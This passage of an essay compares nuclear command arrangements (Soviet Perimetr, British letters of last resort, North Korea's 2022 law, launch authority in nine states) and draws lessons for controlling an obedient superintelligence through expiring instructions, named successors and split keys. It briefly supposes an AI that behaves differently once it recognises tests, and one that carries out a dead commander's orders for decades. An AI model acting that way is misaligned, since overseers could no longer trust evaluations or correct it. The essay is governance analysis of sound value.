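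The system should have to report its actions, starting with the first. It could send its report through every available channel and store a copy where it could not alter it. Its permission should end once the commander or a successor is back in contact, and the instruction should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. With an expiry date, officials would have had to reconsider the response against China before 1968, and would have had to notice that the air defence permission had outlasted the weapons.

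The instruction should also forbid the system from passing its permission to other AI systems. If a thousand copies of one model received the same misleading signal, they might all act on it at once, whereas the errors of Felt's subordinates might have been independent.

Eisenhower relied on the judgement of a few generals he trusted, and sent a senior official to make sure they understood the purpose of their instructions as well as the wording. An obedient superintelligence might follow a badly written order more literally than a general would. But its developers could test it in far more simulated emergencies than any general could complete. To be 95% confident that it would misread fewer than one outage in 3.65 million, they would need about 11 million realistic trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to be convincing, since a system that recognised them as tests might behave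 differently in a real emergency.

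## Orders that outlive the commander in Russia and Britain

Under a U.S. plan called Furtherance, generals would decide whether to use nuclear weapons if the president died. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a backup system that could send out a launch order after the leadership had died. British prime ministers write a letter with instructions to follow if they die, and leave it on a submarine.

### How Perimetr works

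Soviet planners began work on Perimetr in the 1970s because they feared that an American strike would destroy the leadership, the General Staff and the links to the missile units before anyone could order retaliation. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a command-and-control specialist, had the job of perfecting the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as troubled and partly automatic. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, later identified the launches as a rehearsal of Perimetr, which entered service in January 1985.

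The fullest recent account comes from Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes a sequence that uses several communication links and reserve command posts, of which Perimetr's are only some:

1. The early-warning system detects a missile attack.
2. The leadership issues a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it makes it possible to transmit a launch order.
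3. Officers in protected command posts wait for that order from the centre.
4. If they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on their own territory, they can issue the order themselves.
5. Command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads, fly over the country and broadcast the order.
6. Surviving missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews. Later versions also transmit to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

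David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich for his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, places the duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground.

The preliminary command makes this a conditional form of predelegation. An American general with Eisenhower's instructions held his authority at all times, whereas the Soviet officers received theirs only after the leaders gave that command. A communications failure outside a crisis therefore did not authorize them to act.

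One event can satisfy both conditions in the fourth step, so they give less protection than they seem to. A single nuclear bomb in Moscow would cause a nuclear explosion and silence the leadership. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum asked in Slate in 2007 whether an accidental or terrorist explosion in Russia could set off the system. On Podvig's account it should not, because without a missile warning the leaders would have had no reason to issue the preliminary command. But if they had already issued it during a crisis, one bomb might be enough to set off the system.

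Podvig retells an incident from Yarynich's book in which the command centre of the missile forces sent the preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error.

### Whether a person still decides

In his 1993 article, Blair described a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders died. The Roanoke Times (1993) reported that some American intelligence analysts thought such a system unlikely but possible. Blair's source, Yarynich, later corrected the account. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the correction was that missiles would respond to the broadcast without their crews, but people in a protected command post still made the final decision. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, agree that leaders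 have to switch on the system, known as Perimetr, and that a person stays in the loop.

Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, described it differently. He said in an interview in the 1990s that the "dead hand" was one of two triggers for the command missiles.

Some of this disagreement is about names. Western writers often use "Dead Hand" for Perimetr, while Podvig reserves "Perimetr" for the communication system, which he says does not respond automatically. The officers who may issue an order belong to the wider command system.

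Soviet officials considered removing the officers. Under one early design, the command missiles, once activated, would have launched automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) explains that planners abandoned the idea because they might have been unable to stop the process. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's defence industry department, complained in a memo that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Podvig posted the memo on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov is unlikely to have lobbied for something the Soviet Union already had, so the memo is good evidence that no fully automatic system was running in 1985, though it doesn't show what Russia built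 afterwards.

### The bunker in the Urals

The dispute returned in September 2026, after the Danish outlet Danwatch, the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, had searched more than two million Russian procurement documents. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel towers and more than 600 kilometres of cable for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. A Russian colonel had written in 2025 that the bunker went on combat duty in 2023. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimetr, wrote in 2026 that Perimetr was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike.

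Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia had never switched the system off. The Dossier Center found a poster of the bunker's history that supports him. He adds that the automatic mode is not entirely new either, since the capability existed in the 1980s. Khalin's claim is about what the equipment can do, and no public evidence shows that Russia has ever left it in automatic mode.

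Podvig also questions how much the mode matters, because if an officer inside a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, wiring the light directly to the key changes little. He worries more about the earlier step, in which computers process the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. He had already argued in *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023) that keeping a human in the loop was not a complete answer.

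His argument holds for an officer who only follows the light, but his own story of the mistaken preliminary command shows that officers do not always follow it. An officer can notice that an order makes no sense. A fixed set of conditions doesn't provide that check, which has some value even if officers perform it unreliably.

### Calming a leader, and deterring an enemy

Supporters of Perimetr argue that it makes a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich told *Wired* in 2009 that its purpose was to avoid a tragic mistake. A leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real.

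Suppose a leader thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being real, and a real attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation. Launching at once means a 90% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting means a 10% chance that an attack goes unanswered, unless there is a backup that can retaliate after the leaders are dead. If the backup works four times out of five, that chance falls to 2%. The leader should arguably wait in either case, but a 2% risk is easier to accept with only ten minutes left to decide.

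The argument assumes that the leader trusts a system nobody has tried in a war. It also leaves out the missiles, because Perimetr preserves the order to fire but doesn't protect the weapons. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that by the time the system acted, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. A leader who expected to lose most of the silos would still be tempted to launch early. However, Perimetr suited Soviet planning well. Podvig reports that from the early 1970s Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

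Perimetr could calm the Soviet leaders as long as they knew about it, but it could not deter an adversary who didn't. America's secret predelegation had the same flaw. Blair's article about Perimetr appeared almost two years after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Belyakov had seen the problem, and his memo added in brackets that the automatic system should come "with a notification to the adversary".

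### Letters of last resort

A new British prime minister is briefed on the Trident missile's destructive power and then handwrites four identically worded letters, one for each of the Vanguard-class submarines that carry it. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a crew opens its letter only after determining that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming.

UK Defence Journal lists four options, which come from *The Human Button*, a BBC radio documentary of 2008. The prime minister can tell the submarine's commander to:

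- retaliate;
- not retaliate;
- use his own judgement;
- place the submarine under an ally's command if possible, with the United States and Australia as the examples.

No official document confirms the list. In *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (tompashby), the Ministry of Defence responds to a freedom of information request about these options by saying it holds no information on them. This does not disprove the list, since the prime minister writes the letters, not the ministry. The prime minister could presumably also write an order that is not on the list.

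The tests for deciding whether the British state has been destroyed are secret, but Peter Hennessy, the historian who presented the documentary, has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. An accident would be unlikely to silence both a national radio station and the naval channels. But the captain could not tell from the silence who had attacked, or whether part of the government had survived but could not transmit. A hidden submarine can keep listening, whereas Russian officers whose silos are under attack may have only minutes.

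### Why the crew needs no code from outside

Britain's missile submarines carry everything needed for a launch, because a crew could not carry out a letter ordering retaliation if it needed a code from a headquarters that the attack had destroyed.

Trust in officers also played a part. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged the defence secretary, Denis Healey, to fit British nuclear weapons with coded locks. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders, according to papers that the BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007.

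A launch takes several people, so the safeguard against a rogue captain is the crew. Even if the letter contained an order not to retaliate, a captain who wanted to could still do so by persuading or deceiving the people whose help he needed.

The defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) suggests the letters are arguably far less important than people assume. A war would probably follow a crisis, during which the prime minister could send orders directly. The letters matter only if everyone entitled to give those orders is dead or cut off.

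### What prime ministers have said

When a prime minister leaves office, the Cabinet Office destroys the unread letters, according to Forces News. No former prime minister has revealed what a letter contained, though several have talked about the decision.

James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, came closest to giving an answer when he told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary, but would never have forgiven himself if he had lived. John Major recalled the shock of learning from the cabinet secretary that he had to write the letters. Lord Guthrie, a former head of the armed forces, said that Tony Blair "went quiet" and, like most prime ministers, had not thought much about it before.

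As defence secretary, Healey might have had to decide in the prime minister's place whether to retaliate. He said in the documentary that he would have chosen not to (Arms Control Wonk, *Trident on the Radio*, 2008).

Healey's answer is easy to defend once the letter is open, because deterrence has already failed and killing millions of people in another country would not bring back anyone in Britain. Before a war, however, an enemy must believe that retaliation is likely. Keeping the contents secret allows a prime minister to choose mercy without weakening the threat. Soviet planners got secrecy wrong, but Britain benefits from it because everyone knows that the letters exist and only their contents are hidden.

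### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has gone furthest in publicizing how it would respond to an attack on its leader. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes a 2022 statute that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger".

The same law lets only Kim Jong Un decide on nuclear use, so it is unclear who would act if he were dead. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the wording may mean that a senior official would authorise the strikes (The Business Standard, *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*). "Automatically" could then describe an officer following a plan without waiting, not necessarily a machine.

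North Korea's trigger is much wider than the British or Russian one, because a command system can be in danger while Kim Jong Un is alive and able to give orders. 19FortyFive reads the clause as a warning that even a cyberattack or a conventional strike meant to cut Kim off from his forces could bring nuclear retaliation. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that publishing conditions for nuclear use makes North Korea's intentions clearer, but she warns that automating command at lower levels could make a crisis less stable. An American or South Korean general who wanted to jam a North Korean radar would have to guess whether an officer in Pyongyang would treat the jamming as the trigger.

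North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and put the full text online in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). The revision strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), and codifies command-and-control protocols, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). The more the forces depend on Kim, the more an enemy might hope to gain by killing him, and the more he needs the threat in the 2022 law.

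### Four points of comparison

| | Perimetr | Letters of last resort | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the trigger | The leaders first, then duty officers (or possibly sensors alone) | The submarine's commander | Unclear, perhaps a designated official |
| Who can revoke the order | Presumably the leaders, while they are in contact | The prime minister or a successor, until the crew opens it | Presumably Kim, while he can reach his forces |
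| What outsiders know of its content | The outline since 1993, but not the targets | That it exists, but not what it orders | The trigger, but not the plan |
| How old it may be when someone carries it out | Minutes or hours, or longer if leaders activate the system early in a crisis | As old as the prime minister's time in office | Unknown |

The orders differ most in their age. Blair became prime minister in May 1997 and left in June 2007, so unless he rewrote his letter, a captain who opened it in Blair's last week in office would have read instructions written ten years earlier. In 1997 Blair could not have known who might attack Britain in 2007, or why. The option to "use your own judgement" works best when the letter is old, because the captain knows at least something about the war that has just happened. The Soviet officers needed less discretion, since their leaders would have activated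 the system on the day of the attack.

The Russian and British orders take effect only when the people entitled to cancel them are dead or out of reach, so by then they are irrevocable. Britain limits this problem beforehand by destroying the letters when the prime minister who wrote them leaves office. Kim might still be able to stop a North Korean strike before launch, because an attack can endanger his command system without cutting him off.

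### An AI system whose commander has died

The commander of a superintelligence could die of a stroke in peacetime, with the country's courts and officials still at work and probably several people claiming to be the successor. But an obedient superintelligence might go on carrying out the dead commander's last instruction. If that instruction was to keep a border closed or stop a rival company from catching up, the system could pursue it for decades, whereas a submarine's task ends once it has fired its missiles.

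Long before the Cold War, lawyers used the phrase "dead hand" for the control people keep over their property after they die. The traditional common-law rule against perpetuities restricts that control, broadly, to the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. Orders left to a superintelligence would need a much shorter limit, because it could do far more in a month than a family trust can in a generation.

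The simplest limit is to treat every instruction like an emergency instruction and let it lapse unless the commander keeps renewing it. The system then doesn't have to judge whether the commander is dead, which an enemy might fake. The renewal interval is hard to choose because a long one leaves a dead commander's instructions in force for months, while a short one causes false lapses whenever a living commander forgets to renew. The table assumes, for illustration, that a living commander misses 1% of renewals and that the misses are independent.

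| Rule | Average time the instruction outlives the commander | False lapses per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Renew every 90 days | 45 days | 0.04 |
| Renew every week | 3.5 days | 0.5 |
| Renew every day | 0.5 days | 3.7 |
| Renew every day, lapse after three misses in a row | 2.5 days | 0.0004 |

The last rule is better than weekly renewal on both counts, because a living commander gets three chances to renew. In practice, missed renewals would not be independent, since a week in hospital would cause several in a row. But a commander who is unconscious for three days cannot command, so a lapse would be correct. A more serious weakness is that aides could hide the commander's death and keep renewing with the commander's code. Requiring someone outside the commander's staff to confirm each renewal would make this harder.

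What happens after a lapse matters as much as its timing, and the four British options are a useful list of defaults. Telling the system to carry on would defeat the purpose of the expiry. Telling it to stop everything could kill people if it was running hospitals or a power grid. Telling it to use its own judgement would be worse than giving a captain the same freedom, because the captain has a limited number of missiles and eventually runs out of food, while the superintelligence would command itself indefinitely.

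The remaining option, passing to someone else's command, seems the best of the four. The system could finish or maintain any work that would hurt people if it stopped, start nothing new, and wait for a successor whom the law or the developer's charter had already named. Because this default is so mild, a false lapse would do little harm, and the interval could be short.

Revocation is harder to secure, because the commander might have told the system to ignore every successor. An obedient system would comply if the commander had the right to give that instruction. The commander would therefore have to be unable to change the expiry or the line of succession alone. For example, changing either could require the kind of multi-person approval that suits changes to the model itself.

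Secrecy would help much less in commanding a superintelligence than it helps Britain. A rival who knew that the system stopped when its commander died would have a motive for murder. Publicly naming a successor would remove most of that motive. A secret instruction would also prevent anyone from checking what the commander had arranged.

The commander might have left orders to punish anyone who removed the commander from power. Such orders could deter an assassin, as North Korea's law is meant to do, but they would equally threaten a court that ordered the commander's arrest or a legislature that voted for dismissal. Loss of contact looks the same in each case, and a commander who wanted to stay in power would have no reason to write an exception for lawful removal.

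## Who can release nuclear weapons in the nine nuclear-armed states

In the United States, France and North Korea, one person can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have given that authority, at least on paper, to councils chaired by the prime minister. Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states in 2019 and found that hardly anyone had made such a comparison since a 1975 report to the House of Representatives. One exception was a short comparison by the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2017.

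Lewis and Tertrais divide seven of the nine states into two groups. They count the United States, France and Russia as presidential systems, in which one elected leader decides. In the parliamentary systems (Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel), ministers expect to decide together, even where the law names only the prime minister. China and North Korea fit neither group. Wellerstein, in a paper for the Nautilus Institute, finds instead that practically every nuclear-armed state relies on a single leader. The disagreement is mostly about whether a council under a prime minister makes the decision or only gives advice.

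The table starts from the 2019 survey and adds later changes. Rows with 2019 in the last column describe the procedure as of that year.

| State | Who decides in law | Who else takes part | Who stands in for a lost leader | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Officers who authenticate the order; advisers have no veto | Vice president, then the Speaker of the House | Strong |
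| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff, possibly with a veto | Prime minister | Good on the law, old and conflicting on procedure |
| Britain | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official, who authenticate the order | Up to three secretly chosen ministers | Good, mostly from historians and former officials (2019) |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff, who enters a second code | President of the Senate; secret rules for emergencies | Good on the law, testimony on procedure (2019) |
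| China | Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping | Unclear; January 2026 removals left one general beside Xi | Nobody known | Weak |
| Israel | No public rule | Probably the prime minister and the defence minister | An acting prime minister | Weak, because Israel does not acknowledge its weapons (2019) |
| India | Political Council, with the final decision left to the prime minister | Probably the national security adviser | An alternate authority with unknown members | Fair (2019) |
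| Pakistan | National Command Authority under the prime minister | Army chief and other senior officers | Civilians first, under the older rules | Good on the law, weak on how the council would act |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Unclear | Unclear, possibly a relative | The law is public, the practice unknown |

Even the American evidence has gaps. Knight-Boyle cites Pentagon guidance from November 2024 that reaffirms the president's sole authority, but officials have contradicted one another about whether the order passes through the defence secretary. Brian McKeon, a former acting head of Pentagon policy, told the Senate in 2017 that it does. William Perry, a former defence secretary, said that it doesn't have to, and that the secretary could not stop it anyway.

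### Russia's three briefcases

Russian doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and the November 2024 version kept that rule, but the procedure appears more collective. The president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase called a Cheget, which entered service in 1985. A Cheget is a communication device connected to a network reserved for the country's leaders, whereas the American "football" mainly holds strike options. The General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the launch order to the forces.

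Nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether one briefcase is enough to authorise a launch. Valery Yarynich, the specialist who worked on Perimetr, wrote in 2003 that the three officials prepare the permission together. Bruce Blair described a stricter Soviet procedure, in which the president and the defence minister sent separate codes and the chief of the General Staff combined them and added a third. If Russia still works that way, either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff could block a launch by doing nothing. But Lewis and Tertrais also report that the briefcases are neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. They don't settle whether one briefcase is enough, and they rely on accounts that are more than 20 years old.

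From 2008 to 2012, Dmitry Medvedev was Russia's president and Vladimir Putin was prime minister. The law gave Medvedev the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to believe that he would have used them without Putin's approval.

### The coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut its telephone lines. The officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, also lost their connection, and they took the briefcase back to Moscow the next day. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had a second briefcase. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third and cooperated with Yazov. Until the coup collapsed on 21 August, Gorbachev had no briefcase, and the men who had them did not answer to him.

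No evidence has emerged that the plotters meant to use nuclear weapons. If a valid permission needed the president's code, they could not have produced one properly. But the missing code might not have stopped them, since the General Staff had the launch codes. Blair describes the president and the defence minister as having the right to use the weapons, and the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces as together having the ability. The heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters, which may have been a better safeguard than the briefcases.

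The plotters also had a legal pretext for replacing Gorbachev, who was healthy. They announced that he was too ill to work and that the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over. In the last Soviet years, nuclear authority did pass to the vice president if the president died or was disabled. The same trick would work on an obedient superintelligence that accepted a successor's word that its commander was unfit. To prevent this, someone who gained nothing from the succession would have to confirm the claim.

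### Pakistan's council and its army

Pakistan's National Command Authority dates from 2000, the year after General Pervez Musharraf seized power. The president chaired it until 2009, when Asif Ali Zardari gave the chair to the prime minister. A 2010 act fixed its membership at five politicians (the prime minister and the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior) and four officers (the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and the heads of the army, navy and air force).

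In 2003 Pakistan's council affirmed that it would decide on nuclear use unanimously. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division (the body that manages the arsenal), said in 2008 that a majority would be enough if consensus proved impossible. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the officers would control the decision, because the division's head joins them on the committee that deals with nuclear use. But that makes five officers and five civilians, which is a tie, and the 2010 act had reduced the division's head to the council's secretary. Their conclusion is better supported by the army's three seizures of power, which a civilian minister would have in mind when considering a vote against the generals.

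The act also allowed the prime minister, after consulting the council, to delegate the council's powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the division, who could in turn delegate them to any employee. A council can therefore limit nuclear use only while it keeps the decision to itself.

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution. The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister must appoint from the army on the army chief's recommendation. According to The Express Tribune, the commander serves for three years, the army chief can recommend three more, and nobody may challenge the appointment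 in court.

The amendment also makes Munir, the most powerful soldier on the nuclear council, harder to dismiss than the prime minister, who chairs it. A field marshal keeps the rank for life, and parliament can remove one only by the procedure for removing a president, which takes a two-thirds majority. A simple majority of the National Assembly can remove the prime minister.

On 24 July 2026 Pakistan's Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza as the first strategic commander (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*, 2026). Two retired Indian generals, writing in The Quint, noted that he had never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's strategic forces, and expected the army chief to become the council's deputy chairman. On 20 August the National Assembly amended the act that governs the council while the opposition boycotted the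 vote (The Express Tribune, *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill the same day (News Makers, *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026*, 2026).

An army chief who was deputy chairman might be next in line if the prime minister were lost. Pakistani officials had earlier told Lewis and Tertrais that a minister would take the chair in that case, and that authority would reach a military officer only at the seventh level of succession.

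Commentators disagree about how much has changed. The Wire, an Indian outlet, argues that the amendment puts nuclear authority entirely in Munir's hands. An article in Asia Times counters that the prime minister still chairs the council and the fundamentals are the same. A Pakistani rebuttal in The News adds that the old structure was never truly balanced among the services. Both defences are partly right, since the prime minister kept the chair and the army already dominated. But the old joint chairman held a separate office under the constitution, while the new commander owes the job to the army chief, so fewer people near the decision can now safely disagree with Munir.

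The council can also be useful to Pakistan without deciding anything. During the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's military worried foreign governments just by announcing that the prime minister had called a meeting of the council. The defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned.

### India's council and its prime minister

India set up its own council system in 2003 and kept soldiers further from the decision. Only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, may authorise nuclear use. Its members reportedly include the ministers of defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and finance, along with the national security adviser. The service chiefs sit on a separate Executive Council, which carries out the Political Council's directions. Since 2020 a chief of defence staff has advised the councils on military matters.

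A 2017 military doctrine supports both readings of this arrangement in one sentence. It calls the Political Council the only body empowered to decide on nuclear issues, but leaves the ultimate decision to use the weapons "solely with the prime minister." Read literally, the doctrine lets the council prevent a launch only by persuading the prime minister, who chairs it.

India's national security adviser may be a stronger check, although the prime minister chooses who holds the post. The adviser connects the politicians with Strategic Forces Command, which operates the weapons. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' comparison, Vipin Narang suggested that a prime minister may be unable to release the weapons without the adviser's help.

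As another safeguard, India's civilian atomic energy and defence research agencies used to hold the warheads until an order came, so a general could not have used one without their cooperation. The 2017 doctrine describes Strategic Forces Command as controlling all the warheads as well as the missiles and aircraft. If that is accurate, India has given up part of the separation between warheads and the military that Truman insisted on in 1948.

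### China's shrinking commission

China's nuclear forces come under the Central Military Commission. In 2017 its chairman, Xi Jinping, was the only civilian among its seven members. Lewis and Tertrais thought that the decision to release nuclear weapons would probably be his alone, though he might consult the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee if there was time. The constitution supports this view, because it makes the chairman responsible for all the commission's work and does not provide for the other members to outvote him.

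China divides the work of launching. Several steps need at least two authorised officers, and a launch aborts if any step fails verification. Gregory Kulacki told the Union of Concerned Scientists that missiles and warheads have different commands, each of which receives its own order from the top leadership. But the missile force also practises skipping levels of command, so that a headquarters can give orders directly to a launch unit. This saves time and also removes officers who might have questioned the order.

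On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counts more than 100 senior officers who have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported an accusation that Zhang had given nuclear weapons data to the United States, according to Semafor's *China's top general is ousted as Xi ramps up crackdown* (2026).

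ISDP's *Command without Trust* notes that the removals left Xi with one colleague on the commission, Zhang Shengmin, who is responsible for fighting corruption in the armed forces. The Institute for the Study of War concludes that the commission had become an extension of Xi's will and warns that he may now hear only from sycophants.

The purge removed people who could have told Xi that an attack warning looked doubtful or that a plan would fail, and it showed any replacements what might happen to them. It did not abolish a veto, since the commission probably never had a vote that could bind him. The purge also made succession harder. China has no known procedure for replacing a lost leader in a nuclear crisis, and Lewis and Tertrais had already expected a sudden loss to cause a struggle for power.

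### France, Britain, Israel and North Korea

The French president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone. Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly partly because the office would control the bomb, and France made that change in 1962. After the president gives the order, the head of the president's military staff authenticates it with a second code, according to testimony. France also runs a separate security chain alongside the one that carries out the order. In most cases it includes a special unit of gendarmes, who report to the defence minister's office and help ensure that the forces do only what the president ordered. None of these checks limits what the president can order.

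In Britain the prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons, although Cold War papers described this as a collective decision by senior ministers if time allowed. The historian Peter Hennessy believed that the chief of the defence staff had to add a second set of codes. Former officials strongly dispute this, and Lewis and Tertrais agree with them. A prime minister may name up to three secret deputies, a practice that lapsed after the Cold War and returned in 2001. The letters aboard the submarines apply only if all of these people are lost.

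Israel's arrangements probably date from 1967 and require at least one person besides the prime minister, most likely the defence minister. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 of three keys held by civilian and military leaders, but nobody has confirmed this. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, as Benjamin Netanyahu was doing when Lewis and Tertrais wrote. If the rule names only the two offices, a prime minister who holds both could meet it alone.

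North Korea is the most open of the nine states about leaving the decision to one person. A 2013 law reserved the final order for the supreme commander, a post Kim Jong Un has held since 2011, and a 2022 law kept the decision with him. North Korea is also the only one of the nine that has not claimed to use a two-person rule, though Lewis and Tertrais caution that very little information comes out of the country.

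### Consent between allies

States have also tried to share the decision with one another. The Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943, gave the United States and Britain each a veto over the other's use of the bomb. The British government did not seriously consider refusing its use on Japan, and Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's consent at a meeting in Washington on 4 July 1945.

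Britain's veto over the use of American nuclear weapons did not last long after the war. Leading senators learned of the agreement in 1947, the year after the Atomic Energy Act, and were appalled that a foreign government had any say over American weapons. In January 1948 Britain formally gave up its right to consent in return for a limited exchange of information. Only the United States had the bomb at the time, so Britain had little leverage to keep the agreement.

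Britain's later assurances were weaker. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that their governments would decide jointly on any emergency use of American bases in Britain, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In NATO's 1962 guidelines, the nuclear powers promised to consult their allies if time and circumstances permitted. The US president would judge whether time permitted, so the promise depended on his willingness to consult.

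Lewis and Tertrais note that all NATO members must agree before the alliance uses nuclear weapons collectively, but that the United States, Britain and France can still use theirs alone. In July 2025, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, but each kept the freedom to use its own weapons alone.

Britain and the United States shared physical control of the Thor missile. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 of these American missiles in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could block a nuclear strike without relying on the other's promise to consult it. But the keys controlled only those 60 missiles, and the United States had a far larger arsenal that it could use without asking Britain.

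Governments that built a superintelligence together could copy the Thor arrangement by splitting the key to the model's weights, so that the system could not start without all of them. As with Thor, each partner's veto would be worth much less once another partner had a comparable system of its own.

### Whether council members are free to refuse

Most of the people who might check a leader's use of nuclear weapons owe their jobs to that leader. The Russian president appoints the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The Indian prime minister chooses the ministers on the Political Council, and Xi Jinping can have members of the Central Military Commission investigated. In Pakistan the dependence is partly reversed, because a prime minister may need the army's support to stay in office.

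A simple model shows how quickly this weakens a vote. Suppose the leader wants a reckless strike and controls some of the votes on a nine-member council, including the leader's own. Each remaining member decides independently, with a 20% chance of agreeing. The figures are illustrative.

| Votes the leader controls | Chance of approval by majority | Chance of approval if all must agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
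| 1 | 5.6% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.006% |
| 4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% |

A leader with only one sure vote has to win over four of the other eight members, while a leader with four needs just one of the remaining five. Pakistan's council under the 2010 act comes close to the fourth row if its four officers vote as a bloc, since they would then need only one civilian. Requiring unanimity is a much stronger safeguard, because even a leader who controlled eight votes would have only a 20% chance of winning the ninth. But it would also allow one frightened, stubborn or unreachable member to prevent a response to a real attack.

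On a board that commands a superintelligence, the number of members would therefore matter less than how many of them the chair cannot appoint, dismiss or arrest. The board's vote would also have to control the system itself, or a chair who lost the vote could give the instruction anyway.

Some councils have members with power independent of the leader. Israeli cabinets are usually coalitions, and a party that leaves can bring down the government. In July 2022, dozens of British ministers resigned over two days, forcing Boris Johnson to announce his own resignation. In a nuclear crisis, resignations at that pace would be useful only if the leader were prepared to wait.

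### Whether a vote has ever stopped a leader

No formal vote is known to have stopped a leader from using nuclear weapons. Perhaps the closest case is a meeting of the Soviet Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 22 October 1962. Its members considered letting their commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion. Anastas Mikoyan, a longtime colleague of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, argued against it, and the order sent that night did not allow their use. The surviving notes are brief and do not show a vote against Khrushchev. But his colleagues had power of their own, since they removed him from office two years later.

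Arnan Azaryahu, an Israeli government adviser, said decades later that during the war of October 1973 the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The story rests largely on his testimony. If it is true, it shows why requiring two people to agree can be safer than letting either act alone, although giving Meir sole authority would have produced the same result.

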